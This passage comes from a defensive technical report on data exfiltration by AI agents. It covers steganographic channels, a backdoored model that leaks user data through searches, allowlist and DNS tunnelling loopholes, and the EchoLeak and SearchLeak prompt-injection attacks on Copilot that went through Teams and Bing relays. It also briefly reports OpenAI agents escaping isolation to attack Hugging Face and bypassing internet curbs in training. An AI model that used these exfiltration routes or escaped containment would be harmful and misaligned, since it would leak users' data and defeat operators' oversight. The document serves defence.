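| Spaces, punctuation, synonyms, base64 text | 0% | 100% |
| Timing of messages | no figure | 100% |
| Mean reported in the paper | 60.2% | 100% |

With the default settings, the monitor logged the hidden data in the second row every time but let it through. The 60.2% mean is hard to check because Metere says it covers eleven channels, but the paper's table lists only ten. The nine channels with a default figure average 55.6%.

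A reduction of 100% means only that this decoder could no longer recover the data. Someone might still get a message through, for example by using synonyms that the monitor doesn't know. The test also doesn't show how often the monitor would flag or damage harmless messages. The first stage could damage some of them, because Persian spelling and many emoji use an invisible character, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would corrupt a message in Russian. Metere nevertheless describes this stage as lossless, on the grounds that the characters it removes have no legitimate use in an agent's text.

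Random delays or rounding the sending times didn't fully hide the timing signal. To hide it fully, the monitor has to release messages at a constant rate, which makes users wait. For images, the monitor slightly changes the colours to destroy data in the two lowest bits of each value. Metere acknowledges that data in higher bits would survive, and that the average brightness of an image can still carry up to 3 bits at the default setting. Even a perfect monitor lets the agent leak one bit, because the agent can choose whether to send a message at all.

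### Leaks that look like searches

The Back-Reveal attack hides data in the kind of request an agent makes all the time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a model that someone has trained to leak data and published for others to download. On certain topics, the model reads what the agent has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like an ordinary search. The server that receives the data returns useful information on the topic, so the user gets a good answer and has little reason to suspect anything.

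Checking incoming content for prompt injection doesn't prevent the first leak, because the instruction is already in the model. Checking whether search results are relevant doesn't help much, since the attacker can make them relevant. A scanner that decodes the request might find the user's name and location, but legitimate searches, such as one for a nearby doctor, also contain them. An operator could look for requests that follow soon after the agent reads its stored data about the user, but personal assistants often make such requests to give better answers.

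An operator can reduce the risk by using models from a source they trust and by denying the search tool access to stored personal data. A request's destination is also easier to check than its contents. The attack works only if the agent contacts a server the attacker controls, and Zhang and Pei acknowledge that services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed.

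## What does a list of allowed domains stop?

A domain allowlist stops an agent from sending data directly to any host outside the list, however the data is disguised. Base64 encoding, encryption and splitting a key into pieces can all get a secret past a content scanner, but the proxy blocks requests by destination, which these methods don't change.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes an attack that a list of allowed domains can block. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, and the report contains a script that sends details of the latest commit to an outside server. If that server isn't on the list, the script fails even though Codex ran it. Willison thought it sensible that OpenAI keeps internet access off by default and offers a domain list to people who turn it on.

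A domain identifies a service, however, and many services accept data on behalf of anyone with an account. Suppose an agent may contact api.github.com, which programs use to work with GitHub. Both of these requests go to that host:

```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/our-company/app/issues
POST https://api.github.com/repos/someone-else/notes/issues
```

The first request posts text to the company's own repository and the second posts it to a stranger's. A domain list permits both.

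Network isolation stops an agent from leaking sensitive information only if no attacker can receive that information through a permitted service. When Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, it wrote that network isolation "prevents a prompt-injected Claude from leaking sensitive information". It now warns in its documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for exfiltration.

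### Domains that strangers share

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes common allowlist entries that let data out, each of which needs a different, narrower rule. One is npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Anyone with a free account can publish a package there, so a prompt injection could get an agent to publish private data where the attacker can read it.

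Most agents only need to install packages. npm installs them with GET requests and publishes with PUT, so a rule that permits only GET and HEAD blocks publishing. It also blocks npm's check for known vulnerabilities, which uses POST. Codex offers a similar rule that permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), the local version also turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted connection is only reading data.

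Method rules work less well for GitHub, where an agent could upload data to a public repository or a gist, a page for sharing snippets of text. Git's usual HTTPS protocol uses POST both to download and to upload code, so a ban on POST also prevents the agent from cloning a repository. A path rule can distinguish uploads from downloads, because the address contains the repository's name and the operation. But GitHub also has a GraphQL interface, where every request goes to the same path and the body specifies the repository. The operator has to block that interface or use a proxy that can interpret the body.

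A rule that limits HTTP methods can fail completely for Google Docs. PromptArmor points out that docs.google.com also hosts Google Forms, and that a pre-filled form link can send data to the form's owner in a GET request. The operator could instead permit only the paths of the documents the agent needs, since each path contains the document's identifier.

Some business services also support tenant rules, in which a company's proxy adds a header that restricts sign-ins to the company's own accounts. Such a rule would stop the agent from signing in to an attacker's account, but not from sending data through a public form that accepts anonymous answers.

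Wildcards for cloud platforms are especially risky. An operator who wants an agent to reach one storage bucket on AWS may allow `*.amazonaws.com`, but any AWS customer can create a bucket whose address matches. PromptArmor recommends allowing the exact host. If customers share a host and the bucket's name is in the path, the operator also needs a path rule.

GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, lists `github-cloud.s3.amazonaws.com` as an exact host and limits Google's shared storage host to particular paths, such as `/pub-packages/`. Exact entries still need upkeep. If a company deletes a bucket, someone else may be able to register its name, so the operator should also remove the entry from the allowlist.

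The same entry can mean different things in different products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Docker's *Policies* state that `example.com` matches only that host. GitHub says that a domain entry in Copilot's firewall also covers every subdomain. An operator who copies a list from Docker to Copilot may therefore allow more than intended.

### Requests with someone else's key

A request's credentials usually determine which account receives the data. PromptArmor warns that if a service lets account holders upload or post data, an attacker can have the agent send data there with the attacker's key. The agent has to contact its model provider, which may be such a service, since some providers store files that customers upload.

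An operator can close much of this gap with a proxy that decrypts each request, removes any credentials the agent attached, and adds the company's own credential, which the agent never holds. The data then goes to the company's account or the request fails. Blaxel, which sells agent sandboxes, recommends this kind of proxy in *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* over putting keys in environment variables, from which they may leak into logs or crash reports.

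A proxy that adds the right key without changing other keys protects the user's key, but it doesn't stop an upload that uses an attacker's key. Claude Code's local sandbox can use placeholder keys, as simedw's does, but Anthropic notes in its AWS instructions that requests signed with unmasked credentials aren't affected.

Removing unwanted credentials takes some knowledge of each service. An API may accept a key in a header, a cookie, the query string or the body, and a signed upload link contains its own authorisation. A proxy that removes credentials only from the Authorization header will miss those sent any other way.

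The operator also has to specify where the real key may go. Unless `injectHosts` lists particular hosts, Claude Code's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to every permitted host. An agent that sent the placeholder to the wrong permitted service would then reveal the real key to that service.

Even with the right key, an agent can publish data from the company's own account. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a GitHub proxy that restricts this for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine, lets the agent push code only to the session's current branch, and limits API requests to repositories attached to the session. The limit on repositories should block the request to `someone-else/notes` whichever key the agent uses. But if an attached repository is public, anyone can read the branch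 and any comments the agent posts.

Keeping secrets away from the agent avoids some of these problems. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI gives configured secrets to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud sessions have no dedicated store for secrets, and Anthropic advises users not to put keys in environment variables, where any command can read them.

### Rules for network addresses

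Operators also need to block some destinations by address, because an allowed domain may point to them. Loopback addresses such as 127.0.0.1 lead to the same machine, and private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8 lead to the internal network. On many cloud platforms, the link-local address 169.254.169.254 leads to a metadata service that can issue credentials. An agent that reaches these addresses may find more secrets to leak, or an internal service that can send data out for it.

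By default, Codex's local proxy blocks all three kinds of address, even when an allowed name resolves to one. A wildcard doesn't override the block, so a user who needs a local service has to list it explicitly. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to loopback, link-local or the machine's own addresses. It allows permitted names to resolve to private addresses, which an agent may need to reach the company intranet, but this also exposes more of the internal network. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to any address a permitted name resolved to.

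Blocking the standard private IP ranges doesn't block every sensitive address. Azure uses 168.63.129.16 for its own infrastructure, but that address is in the public range, so a check for private ranges would let it through. GitHub's recommended allowlist for Copilot includes this address and labels it a metadata service.

OpenAI describes its address check as a best effort. The proxy looks up the domain's address and checks it, but the domain's owner may change the address before the connection opens, a technique called DNS rebinding. simedw's proxy prevents this by connecting to the address it has already checked.

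IP addresses work poorly in place of domain names on an allowlist. Many sites on a large hosting network can share an address, so allowing one site's address may also allow the others. Addresses also change, and OpenAI tells people who adapt its example firewall for development containers to plan for that.

### When a permitted service has a flaw

An agent can use a vulnerable service on the allowlist to reach hosts that aren't on it. Suppose an agent may contact only an internal ticket system, and that system fetches any web address a user submits. The agent could reach other sites through the ticket system, and the agent's proxy would log only the requests to the ticket system. This flaw is called server-side request forgery.

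Applications that contain a language model can have the same flaw. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application called TicketOracle and tried to manipulate its model into making unrestricted web requests. They tested five attack scenarios on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially. They argue that the model usually passes the attacker's input to a component that is already vulnerable. Choosing a more resistant model may help, but the operator also needs to fix that component and restrict the application's outgoing traffic.

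In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident.

### What Codex, Claude Code and Copilot permit by default

The three companies' coding agents start with quite different network access:

| Product | Default for shell commands | Ready-made list | Narrower controls |
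|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | no internet access once setup ends | optional; includes github.com, npmjs.org, google.com and azure.com | GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only |
| Codex, local | no network access | none; the proxy's list starts empty | GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only |
| Claude Code, cloud | listed domains only | on; includes gist.github.com, registry.npmjs.org, `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com` | limits on GitHub repositories and branches |
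| Claude Code, local | no network restriction, because the sandbox is off | none; the sandbox's list starts empty | hosts approved for a single command |
| Copilot cloud agent | listed hosts only | on; includes registry.npmjs.org and `*.githubusercontent.com` | rules for a scheme, host and path |

Codex has the safest defaults against exfiltration because they give the agent no network access, but the agent then can't install a missing package or look up current documentation on a live site. Much of the advantage disappears once a user turns on the ready-made list of allowed domains. All three companies' lists include npm, where anyone can publish a package.

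PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that Codex's list contains several exfiltration risks and that attacks previously demonstrated by researchers still worked in May 2026. The entry for githubusercontent.com is useful mainly if it covers subdomains, because GitHub serves files from raw.githubusercontent.com. If the azure.com entry works the same way, it also covers virtual machines that any Azure customer can rent.

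In the local version of Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on `network_proxy`, a separate feature that enforces the domain rules. Turning on `network_proxy` alone leaves the network off.

Claude Code's default list of allowed domains for cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com`, the wildcard that PromptArmor uses as its example of a risky entry. Anthropic says its security proxy also filters content but doesn't explain what the filter looks for, so a careful operator would replace the default list with a custom one.

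On a user's own machine, the sandbox stays off until someone enables it, though Claude Code may still ask for approval before running a command. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When the sandbox is running, a command that needs an unlisted host usually waits for a decision. But in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes the sandbox mandatory, and `strictAllowlist` makes the list strict.

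GitHub turns on Copilot's firewall and recommended list by default, but organisations and repository administrators can turn them off. It acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. GitHub's path rules for shared storage are narrower than Anthropic's wildcards, but its list still allows access to many places where outsiders can publish.

### Blocked work and growing lists

Allowlists also block legitimate work. In October 2025, users complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist* that requests to their own domains failed even after they had asked for full access.

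Blaxel says that an agent that calls three APIs in development often contacts dozens of hosts during real tasks. A new feature may work in testing, where the network is open, but fail in production because nobody added the domain it needs to the list.

Each new tool adds domains to the list. CodeRabbit, a code review service, tells Claude Code users which of its domains to allow and warns that GitHub may redirect downloads to other hosts. Users also add domains as they work. If someone chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code prompts them about a host, the approval carries over to future sessions, even if the command needed that host only once.

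Blaxel recommends building the list from traffic recorded during realistic tests. The operator groups the connections by destination and keeps stable entries, such as operating system mirrors, apart from those needed by a particular agent. The agent's team can then update its own entries without changing the rest. Someone has to review the traffic before using it, because it may include a host that an agent contacted by mistake or under prompt injection. Host names also don't show which accounts received the data.

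Logs of blocked requests help developers find domains missing from the allowed list. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible, so a developer doesn't have to guess why a build failed. But in a public repository, the warning could expose a secret in the command unless GitHub removes the secret.

Giving each task its own list keeps the lists short. A job that updates software packages needs npm but not customer records. A job that answers customers needs those records, and if it shares a list with the first job, it can also publish to npm, which it doesn't need to do.

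GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a system that works this way. Each automated workflow can have its own list, and the default covers only basic infrastructure, such as certificates and common package mirrors. The author of a workflow can add named groups for Python or Node.js instead of looking up every host. Anthropic also groups the permitted domains for Claude's analysis sandbox by purpose. Users can turn off any group except package management, which includes the package registries.

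Claude Code can shorten the list further in its auto mode, where the model lists the hosts that a command needs and a separate classifier reviews them together with the command. Approved hosts are reachable only while that command runs, so old approvals don't accumulate. But a model under prompt injection may list the attacker's host, and blocking it then depends on the classifier rejecting it.

NVIDIA's OpenShell ties each allowed destination to particular programs, according to the company's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?*. A script then can't use the package installer's permission to contact npm. The agent can still run the installer, so the operator also needs a rule against publishing packages.

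None of these methods suits an agent that has to browse the open web, since nobody can list the sites in advance. Blaxel suggests having a proxy authorise each request. Where the task allows it, a safer choice is to give the browsing agent no private data and have another agent, with a short list of allowed domains, handle the confidential work.

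## Why does DNS need its own control?

A DNS lookup can carry data out of a sandbox even if the web proxy blocks every request. Programs normally send lookups to a resolver, not to the proxy. An agent that looks up `printer-works-again.example.com` has sent those three words to whoever runs the name server for example.com. If the agent makes no web request afterwards, the proxy's log has no record of this.

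### The route of a lookup

*Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual steps in a DNS lookup. The program passes the name to a stub resolver, a small piece of software on the same machine, which forwards it to a recursive resolver. The recursive resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the name server for example.com. That server returns either an address or a reply that the name doesn't exist.

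The agent's machine contacts only its own resolver, which then contacts the attacker's name server on the machine's behalf, so a firewall rule against the attacker's address doesn't help. The name doesn't have to exist either, because the name server has to receive it before it can reply.

DNS resolvers cache recent answers, so a resolver may answer a repeated lookup without contacting another server. But when nobody has looked up a name before, the resolver has no cached answer and has to send the name on.

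A privacy feature called QNAME minimisation reduces what the servers along the way learn. It makes no difference to the last one:

| Server | Name received normally | Name received with QNAME minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Root server | `printer-works-again.example.com` | `com` |
| Server for .com | `printer-works-again.example.com` | `example.com` |
| Server for example.com | `printer-works-again.example.com` | `printer-works-again.example.com` |

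DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS records, doesn't prevent exfiltration. It lets a resolver verify that an answer is genuine, but an attacker's name server can give genuine answers about the attacker's own domain.

### How much fits in a name

Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain names*, set the size limits. Each label, the text between two dots, can have at most 63 octets (bytes). The whole name can have 255, including one length byte for each label and a zero byte at the end. Host names normally contain only letters, digits and hyphens, and DNS treats capital and small letters as the same. That leaves enough characters for an encoding with 32 symbols, which holds 5 bits per character:

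```
Whole name                                  255 bytes
example.com, with its length and end bytes  −13
Length bytes of four more labels             −4
Characters left for data                    238

238 × 5 / 8 = 149 bytes
```

Each lookup can therefore carry at most about 150 bytes. The standard permits other byte values in a label, so an unusual name could hold somewhat more.

A single DNS lookup can easily carry two 50-character keys, but a 5 MB file would take at least 34,000 lookups. DNS is therefore much better suited to stealing passwords and keys than to stealing databases.

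DNS can also carry data back to the agent. A DNS answer may contain a text record instead of an address, so an agent could receive instructions without fetching a web page. An operator can configure the resolver to answer only address queries, which leaves much less room for data in the answers. This restriction does little against exfiltration, because the outgoing name is the same whatever type of record the agent asks for.

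From strongest to weakest protection, operators can remove the resolver from the sandbox, restrict it to permitted names, or search its log for suspicious lookups.

### A sandbox with no resolver

An agent that uses a forward proxy can let the proxy do all DNS lookups, so simedw removes the resolver settings from the sandbox and blocks DNS traffic at the firewall. simedw also writes the proxy's address into the container's hosts file, a local list of names and addresses that programs check without using DNS, so that the agent can still find the proxy.

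Some programs try to look up a site's address before they contact the proxy, and these fail without a resolver. Claude Code needs a setting that leaves lookups to the proxy. A program that needs other DNS records, such as one that checks a company's mail settings, won't work at all.

The proxy must check a host name against its list of allowed hosts before looking it up. Otherwise, the agent can put a secret in the host name, and the attacker's name server will receive it before the proxy refuses the connection. simedw's proxy checks the list first. A proxy that allows most of the web can't rely on a list, so it has to scan the host name for secrets before the lookup. The name then at least appears in the proxy's log.

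Not every operator can use this approach. With a server-name filter, such as the AWS firewall for AgentCore Browser, the client has to look up addresses itself, so it needs a resolver.

### Docker's internal networks

A sandbox may have a working resolver even when its operator believes it has none. Docker's internal networks, for example, have a resolver so that containers can find each other by name. simedw warns about this resolver, which can also let data out, depending on the Docker version and the host's settings.

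*Moby's external DNS requests from 'internal' networks could lead to data exfiltration* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2024) describes the problem in Moby, the open-source project on which Docker is built. When a container looked up an external name, Docker normally forwarded the query from within the container's own network. On an internal network, the query failed because it had no way out.

Many Linux machines run a small DNS resolver at a loopback address. Containers couldn't reach it, so when Docker found such a resolver, it forwarded queries from the host's network instead of the container's. This fixed lookups for ordinary containers but also gave containers on internal networks a route to outside name servers.

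A firewall rule that blocks DNS traffic from the container's network could miss these queries because they left from the host. Docker had promised in its documentation that an internal network would completely isolate its containers. The fix began as a public change that nobody had treated as a security issue, and the advisory followed in March 2024.

Versions 25.0.5 and 26.0.0-rc3 fixed the flaw, and the developers planned the same fix for 23.0.11. Docker Desktop never had the flaw, because its resolver uses a different kind of address. On an older version, an operator can specify a DNS server for the container. Docker then has to send queries from the container's network, where they fail.

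According to Moby's release notes, the fix applies only to containers connected exclusively to an internal network. If someone later connects the agent's container to an ordinary network as well, for example to give it access to a database, external DNS lookups may work again.

### A resolver that answers only permitted names

If the agent needs a resolver, the operator can give it one that looks up only the names on an approved list. For any other name, the resolver returns NXDOMAIN, the code for a name that doesn't exist, and sends nothing outside the network. The firewall also has to block access to every other resolver, since the agent could otherwise send its queries to a public one.

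Companies more often use a resolver that blocks known bad names and answers all others. Rose and colleagues recommend such a service, called protective DNS, wherever it is technically feasible. The resolver can update its rules automatically from security companies' lists of domains involved in phishing or malware. This protects office computers, whose users need most of the internet. But blocklists miss newly registered domains, so protective DNS is a weak defence against exfiltration by an agent. For industrial equipment and other connected devices, Rose and colleagues suggest a filter that permits only the systems a device needs. A sandbox with a fixed task can use the same kind of filter.

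Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, tested an allowlist on a DNS resolver. A gateway redirected the sandbox's ordinary DNS queries to this single resolver and dropped all other traffic. An agent in the sandbox tried to send out a fake secret through DNS lookups. The resolver still answered queries for permitted names but refused every query that contained part of the secret and forwarded none of them. Without the allowlist, the same gateway had let the data out.

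The software in the sandbox nevertheless reported that it had sent the secret, because the lookup tool counted any reply as a success, including NXDOMAIN. An investigator who read only the agent's output would have recorded a leak that never happened, but the resolver's log showed the refusals.

The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, so the resolver had to refuse it. The test doesn't cover an attacker with some control over a permitted domain. An entry such as `*.github.com` allows any text before `.github.com`, including a secret, but the query goes to GitHub's name servers, where an outsider normally can't read it. The risk is greater when a domain's owner lets customers run name servers for its subdomains. If the list allows every subdomain of such a domain, an attacker can become a customer and receive the queries.

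Haryati and Zychlinski also warn that a query can be recorded without being detected. The refused names stayed in the log while the agent carried on. Without an alert, the operator may never learn that the agent tried to leak a key. The log also contains the key, in an encoding that anyone can reverse, so the operator should restrict access to the log and replace the key.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service because DNS filtering was insufficient, and OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026).

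Operators must also decide what happens when the filter is unavailable. Some companies use a cloud protective DNS service and let their resolver do unfiltered lookups if that service fails. Rose and colleagues suggest keeping a second filter on the company's own network for such cases. For an agent, refusing all lookups until the filter returns is safer, and the agent can usually wait.

### Encrypted DNS

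A resolver can apply its list only to the queries it receives. Browsers and other programs may have their own DNS software, which ignores the system's settings and sends encrypted queries to a public resolver. A firewall can block most kinds of DNS by port number, but one kind uses the same port as the web:

| Protocol | Port | How a firewall can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DNS | UDP and TCP 53 | by port |
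| DNS over TLS | TCP 853 | by port |
| DNS over QUIC, the transport used by HTTP/3 | UDP 853 | by port |
| DNS over HTTPS | TCP and UDP 443 | by the addresses of known servers |

For DNS over HTTPS, Rose and colleagues recommend both having the company's resolver refuse to look up the names of known public services and having the firewall block the services that have dedicated addresses. Neither measure blocks a server that isn't yet known, and anyone can set one up.

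DNS over HTTPS is less of a problem for a sandbox with a domain allowlist, because the proxy blocks the DNS server like any other website that isn't on the list. If the agent may browse most of the web, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to find the DNS queries.

It is still worth encrypting DNS queries between the agent and the operator's own resolver. Encryption prevents others on the network from reading or changing the queries, and the US government requires federal civilian agencies to use it where their systems support it. The resolver decrypts each query, so it can still check the domain name against its list and keep a log. Tools that only monitor network traffic can no longer read the domain names, so the operator has to collect them at the resolver.

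### Detection by length, rate and distinct names

If an agent has to look up arbitrary names, the operator can only try to detect exfiltration. Rose and colleagues list several signs of it: unusually many queries from one machine, a change in the pattern of queries, odd-looking names with high entropy, and names in known malicious domains. They give no thresholds or detection rates.

A limit on length forces an attacker to use more lookups, and a limit on rate catches an attacker who makes too many. The table shows the minimum number of lookups, assuming 5 bits per character:

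| Characters of data in each name | Lookups for a 50-character key | Lookups for a 5 MB file |
|---|---|---|
| 238 | 1 | 34,000 |
| 63 | 2 | 127,000 |
| 16 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

Any sensible rate limit would catch the file. The key is much harder to catch, because loading a single web page can cause ten or more lookups. An entropy check may catch a full label of 63 random characters, which averages about 4.6 bits per character in this encoding, but it misses short labels, just as it misses short values in a URL.

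The number of distinct names under one domain is often a better sign of exfiltration than the total number of lookups. A program that repeatedly contacts the same service asks for the same few names. An attacker needs a new name for each piece of data, partly because the resolver would answer a repeated one from its cache. But some legitimate software also produces many new names. Mail servers, for example, check senders against blocklists published through DNS, and each sender's address becomes part of a different name. An attacker can also keep the count low by spreading the lookups over several domains or days.

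Detection works better in a sandbox than on an office network because a sandbox with one job should need few domains. Flagging every new domain would produce too many alerts in an office but may be manageable in a sandbox. The resolver can block a domain after an alert, but the lookup that triggered the alert may already have sent the key.

To act on an alert, the operator also needs to know which agent made the lookup. If many sandboxes share a forwarder, the resolver behind it may log only the forwarder's address. Rose and colleagues note that filtering close to the client makes it easier to identify the source, though it may cost more. They also advise keeping a history of which machine had which address. That history is especially important for agents, because a container may exist for only a few minutes and its address may then be reassigned to another.

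Logging every query takes storage and can slow the resolver. Rose and colleagues say organisations should always log queries for names the filter classes as malicious or unauthorised. They accept omitting queries for known safe domains from the copy sent to a monitoring system, provided the organisation keeps a complete log for later investigations.

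## Which requests never pass the agent's proxy?

An agent can cause machines outside its network, such as the user's browser or another company's server, to send data. The agent's output determines what goes into those requests, but the operator's firewall and proxy never handle them.

The table lists four common routes:

| What happens | Machine that sends the data | Control that could inspect the request | Who can install the control |
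|---|---|---|---|
| A browser loads an image or link from the agent's answer | the user's computer | content security policy (images only); web gateway that decrypts traffic | the app's developer; the user's employer |
| A messaging app previews a link | usually the messaging company's server | filter on the preview service | the messaging company |
| A hosted agent fetches a page | the provider's server | the provider's own proxy or URL check | the provider |
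| A tool server makes its own connection | the machine that runs the tool | proxy on the tool server's network | whoever runs the tool server |

### Images and the content security policy

A browser automatically loads any images in the model's answer, but it opens a link only when the user clicks it. The app's developer can restrict images with a content security policy (CSP), the kind of header that Microsoft used for Bing Chat in 2023. The header lists the permitted sources for each kind of content:

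```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example.com
```

Here `'self'` means the app's own site. The `img-src` rule applies to images, and `default-src` applies to most kinds of content that have no rule of their own. If the answer contains an image from any other host, the browser doesn't request it.

A CSP rule can specify a host and a path but not a query string, so a permitted host receives whatever data the query string contains. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, after a redirect browsers also ignore the rule's path and check only the scheme, host and port. An image rule doesn't apply when the user clicks a link.

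Developers can find out which image sources their app needs by starting with a report-only content security policy. The browser still loads every image but reports the ones the policy would have blocked. Some apps don't need images from other sites at all. According to trackr.live, Google AI Studio once had no content security policy, and Google's immediate fix was to show image tags as plain text.

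### EchoLeak

Goldman (2025) reported that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Copilot may therefore retrieve a stranger's email together with confidential documents. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's protections, including a content security policy.

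*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got past each protection. One was a classifier that checked incoming content for prompt injection before it reached the model. Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and didn't mention AI, so the classifier let them through. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce.

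Another filter removed external links from Copilot's answer. Copilot writes in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has several ways to write a link or an image. The filter recognised the usual one but missed others. It would have been safer to convert the answer into the form the browser displays and then check every address, because the notations all produce the same kind of link there.

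The content security policy stopped the browser from loading an image directly from an outside server, but it permitted 29 sources, including wildcards for Bing, SharePoint and Teams. One Teams service accepted a web address in a request and fetched that address itself. The browser could therefore request an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server would pass the data on to the attacker. A browser also checks redirects against the policy, but it cannot check requests that a server makes.

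Aim Labs found a similar relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Blocking the Teams service alone would therefore have left the SharePoint relay open.

Ravia says Aim Labs knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Customers can't edit the policy that Microsoft sends with its page. A company gateway that decrypted employees' web traffic could have read the request to Teams, because it came from the employee's browser. To detect the leak, the gateway would have had to find the second web address inside the Teams address and check where it led. A gateway that exempted Microsoft's domains from decryption would have logged only a connection to Teams.

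### Microsoft's fix and the advice that followed

Microsoft deployed a fix for the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

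Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now removes the overlooked kinds of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude external messages from some of Copilot's answers. These options address the cause more directly, but when they are on, Copilot can't use a customer's email to answer a question about that customer.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect a strict content security policy to block the leak and expect egress monitoring for personal data and URLs to fail. The ratings are theoretical. They refer to "our tests" in one passage, but state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

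For a strict policy, they advise permitting only the app's own domains, without wildcards. That would have removed many of the 29 sources. But Microsoft also owns Teams, so if Copilot needed images from the Teams host that relayed the data, allowing that exact host would have left the gap open. The relay also has to refuse attacker-supplied addresses.

Another listed defence is a signed media proxy. The app loads all images through its own server, which accepts only addresses with a valid, short-lived signature. The app must not sign every image address in the model's answer, because it would then sign the attacker's address too.

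### SearchLeak

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that also let attackers send data out through a permitted Microsoft domain. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the instructions arrived in a link to Copilot Enterprise Search, a tool for searching a company's emails, meetings and files. The page ran the search text in the link as a prompt. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so filters that look for suspicious domains would not block it.

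Microsoft tried to neutralise images in Copilot's answer by wrapping the finished answer in a code block, which makes the browser display an image tag as text. But Copilot streams its answers, and the browser displayed each part as it arrived. By the time Microsoft's software added the code block, the browser had already requested the image.

The content security policy allowed that request because it went to Bing. When Bing searches by image, its servers fetch the image from whatever address the request contains, so Bing contacted the attacker's server, just as Teams had in EchoLeak.

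| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Where the instructions were | in an email | in a link |
| What the user had to do | ask Copilot a question | click the link |
| Why the output filter failed | it missed some ways of writing links and images | it ran after the browser had requested the image |
| Permitted service that passed the data on | Teams | Bing |
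| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 |

The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but a year later the policy still allowed Bing, which would fetch any address it received.

Between 29 July and 20 August 2026, the former Aim Labs team, now Cato AI Labs, reported three more attacks on Copilot, which it calls ReLeak. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, one of them used an image and Bing as a relay. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no exploitation.

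Microsoft rates SearchLeak as critical, but its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of only 6.5. It also says that nobody had exploited the flaw, that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and that customers did not need to act. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The scores differ because the database assumed that the attack needed no action from the user, while Microsoft counted the user's click, according to the scoring history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026).

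### How to find relays among permitted domains

Taler advises security teams to review every domain in a content security policy and treat any that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible exfiltration channel. This requires knowing what each service does, which may not be clear from its name. A wildcard makes the review harder because it also covers services that the domain's owner adds later.

Browser reports don't help much with this. trackr.live points out that they can include the browser's request to Bing only if it breaks the policy, and that they never include Bing's request to the attacker. A developer who sees no violations may conclude that the policy works.

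A company gateway can decode requests to permitted services and apply the usual checks to any web address inside them. Entropy checks would have been little use against the SearchLeak demonstration because it sent ordinary words with underscores in place of spaces. A pattern for security codes might have caught it.

Some harmless requests look similar. QuickChart and Mermaid.ink draw charts and diagrams from content included in the image address, so an app that uses them sends that content to an outside company by design. trackr.live recommends deciding whether to allow such a service based on how sensitive the content is, not on the service's reputation.

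### Link previews
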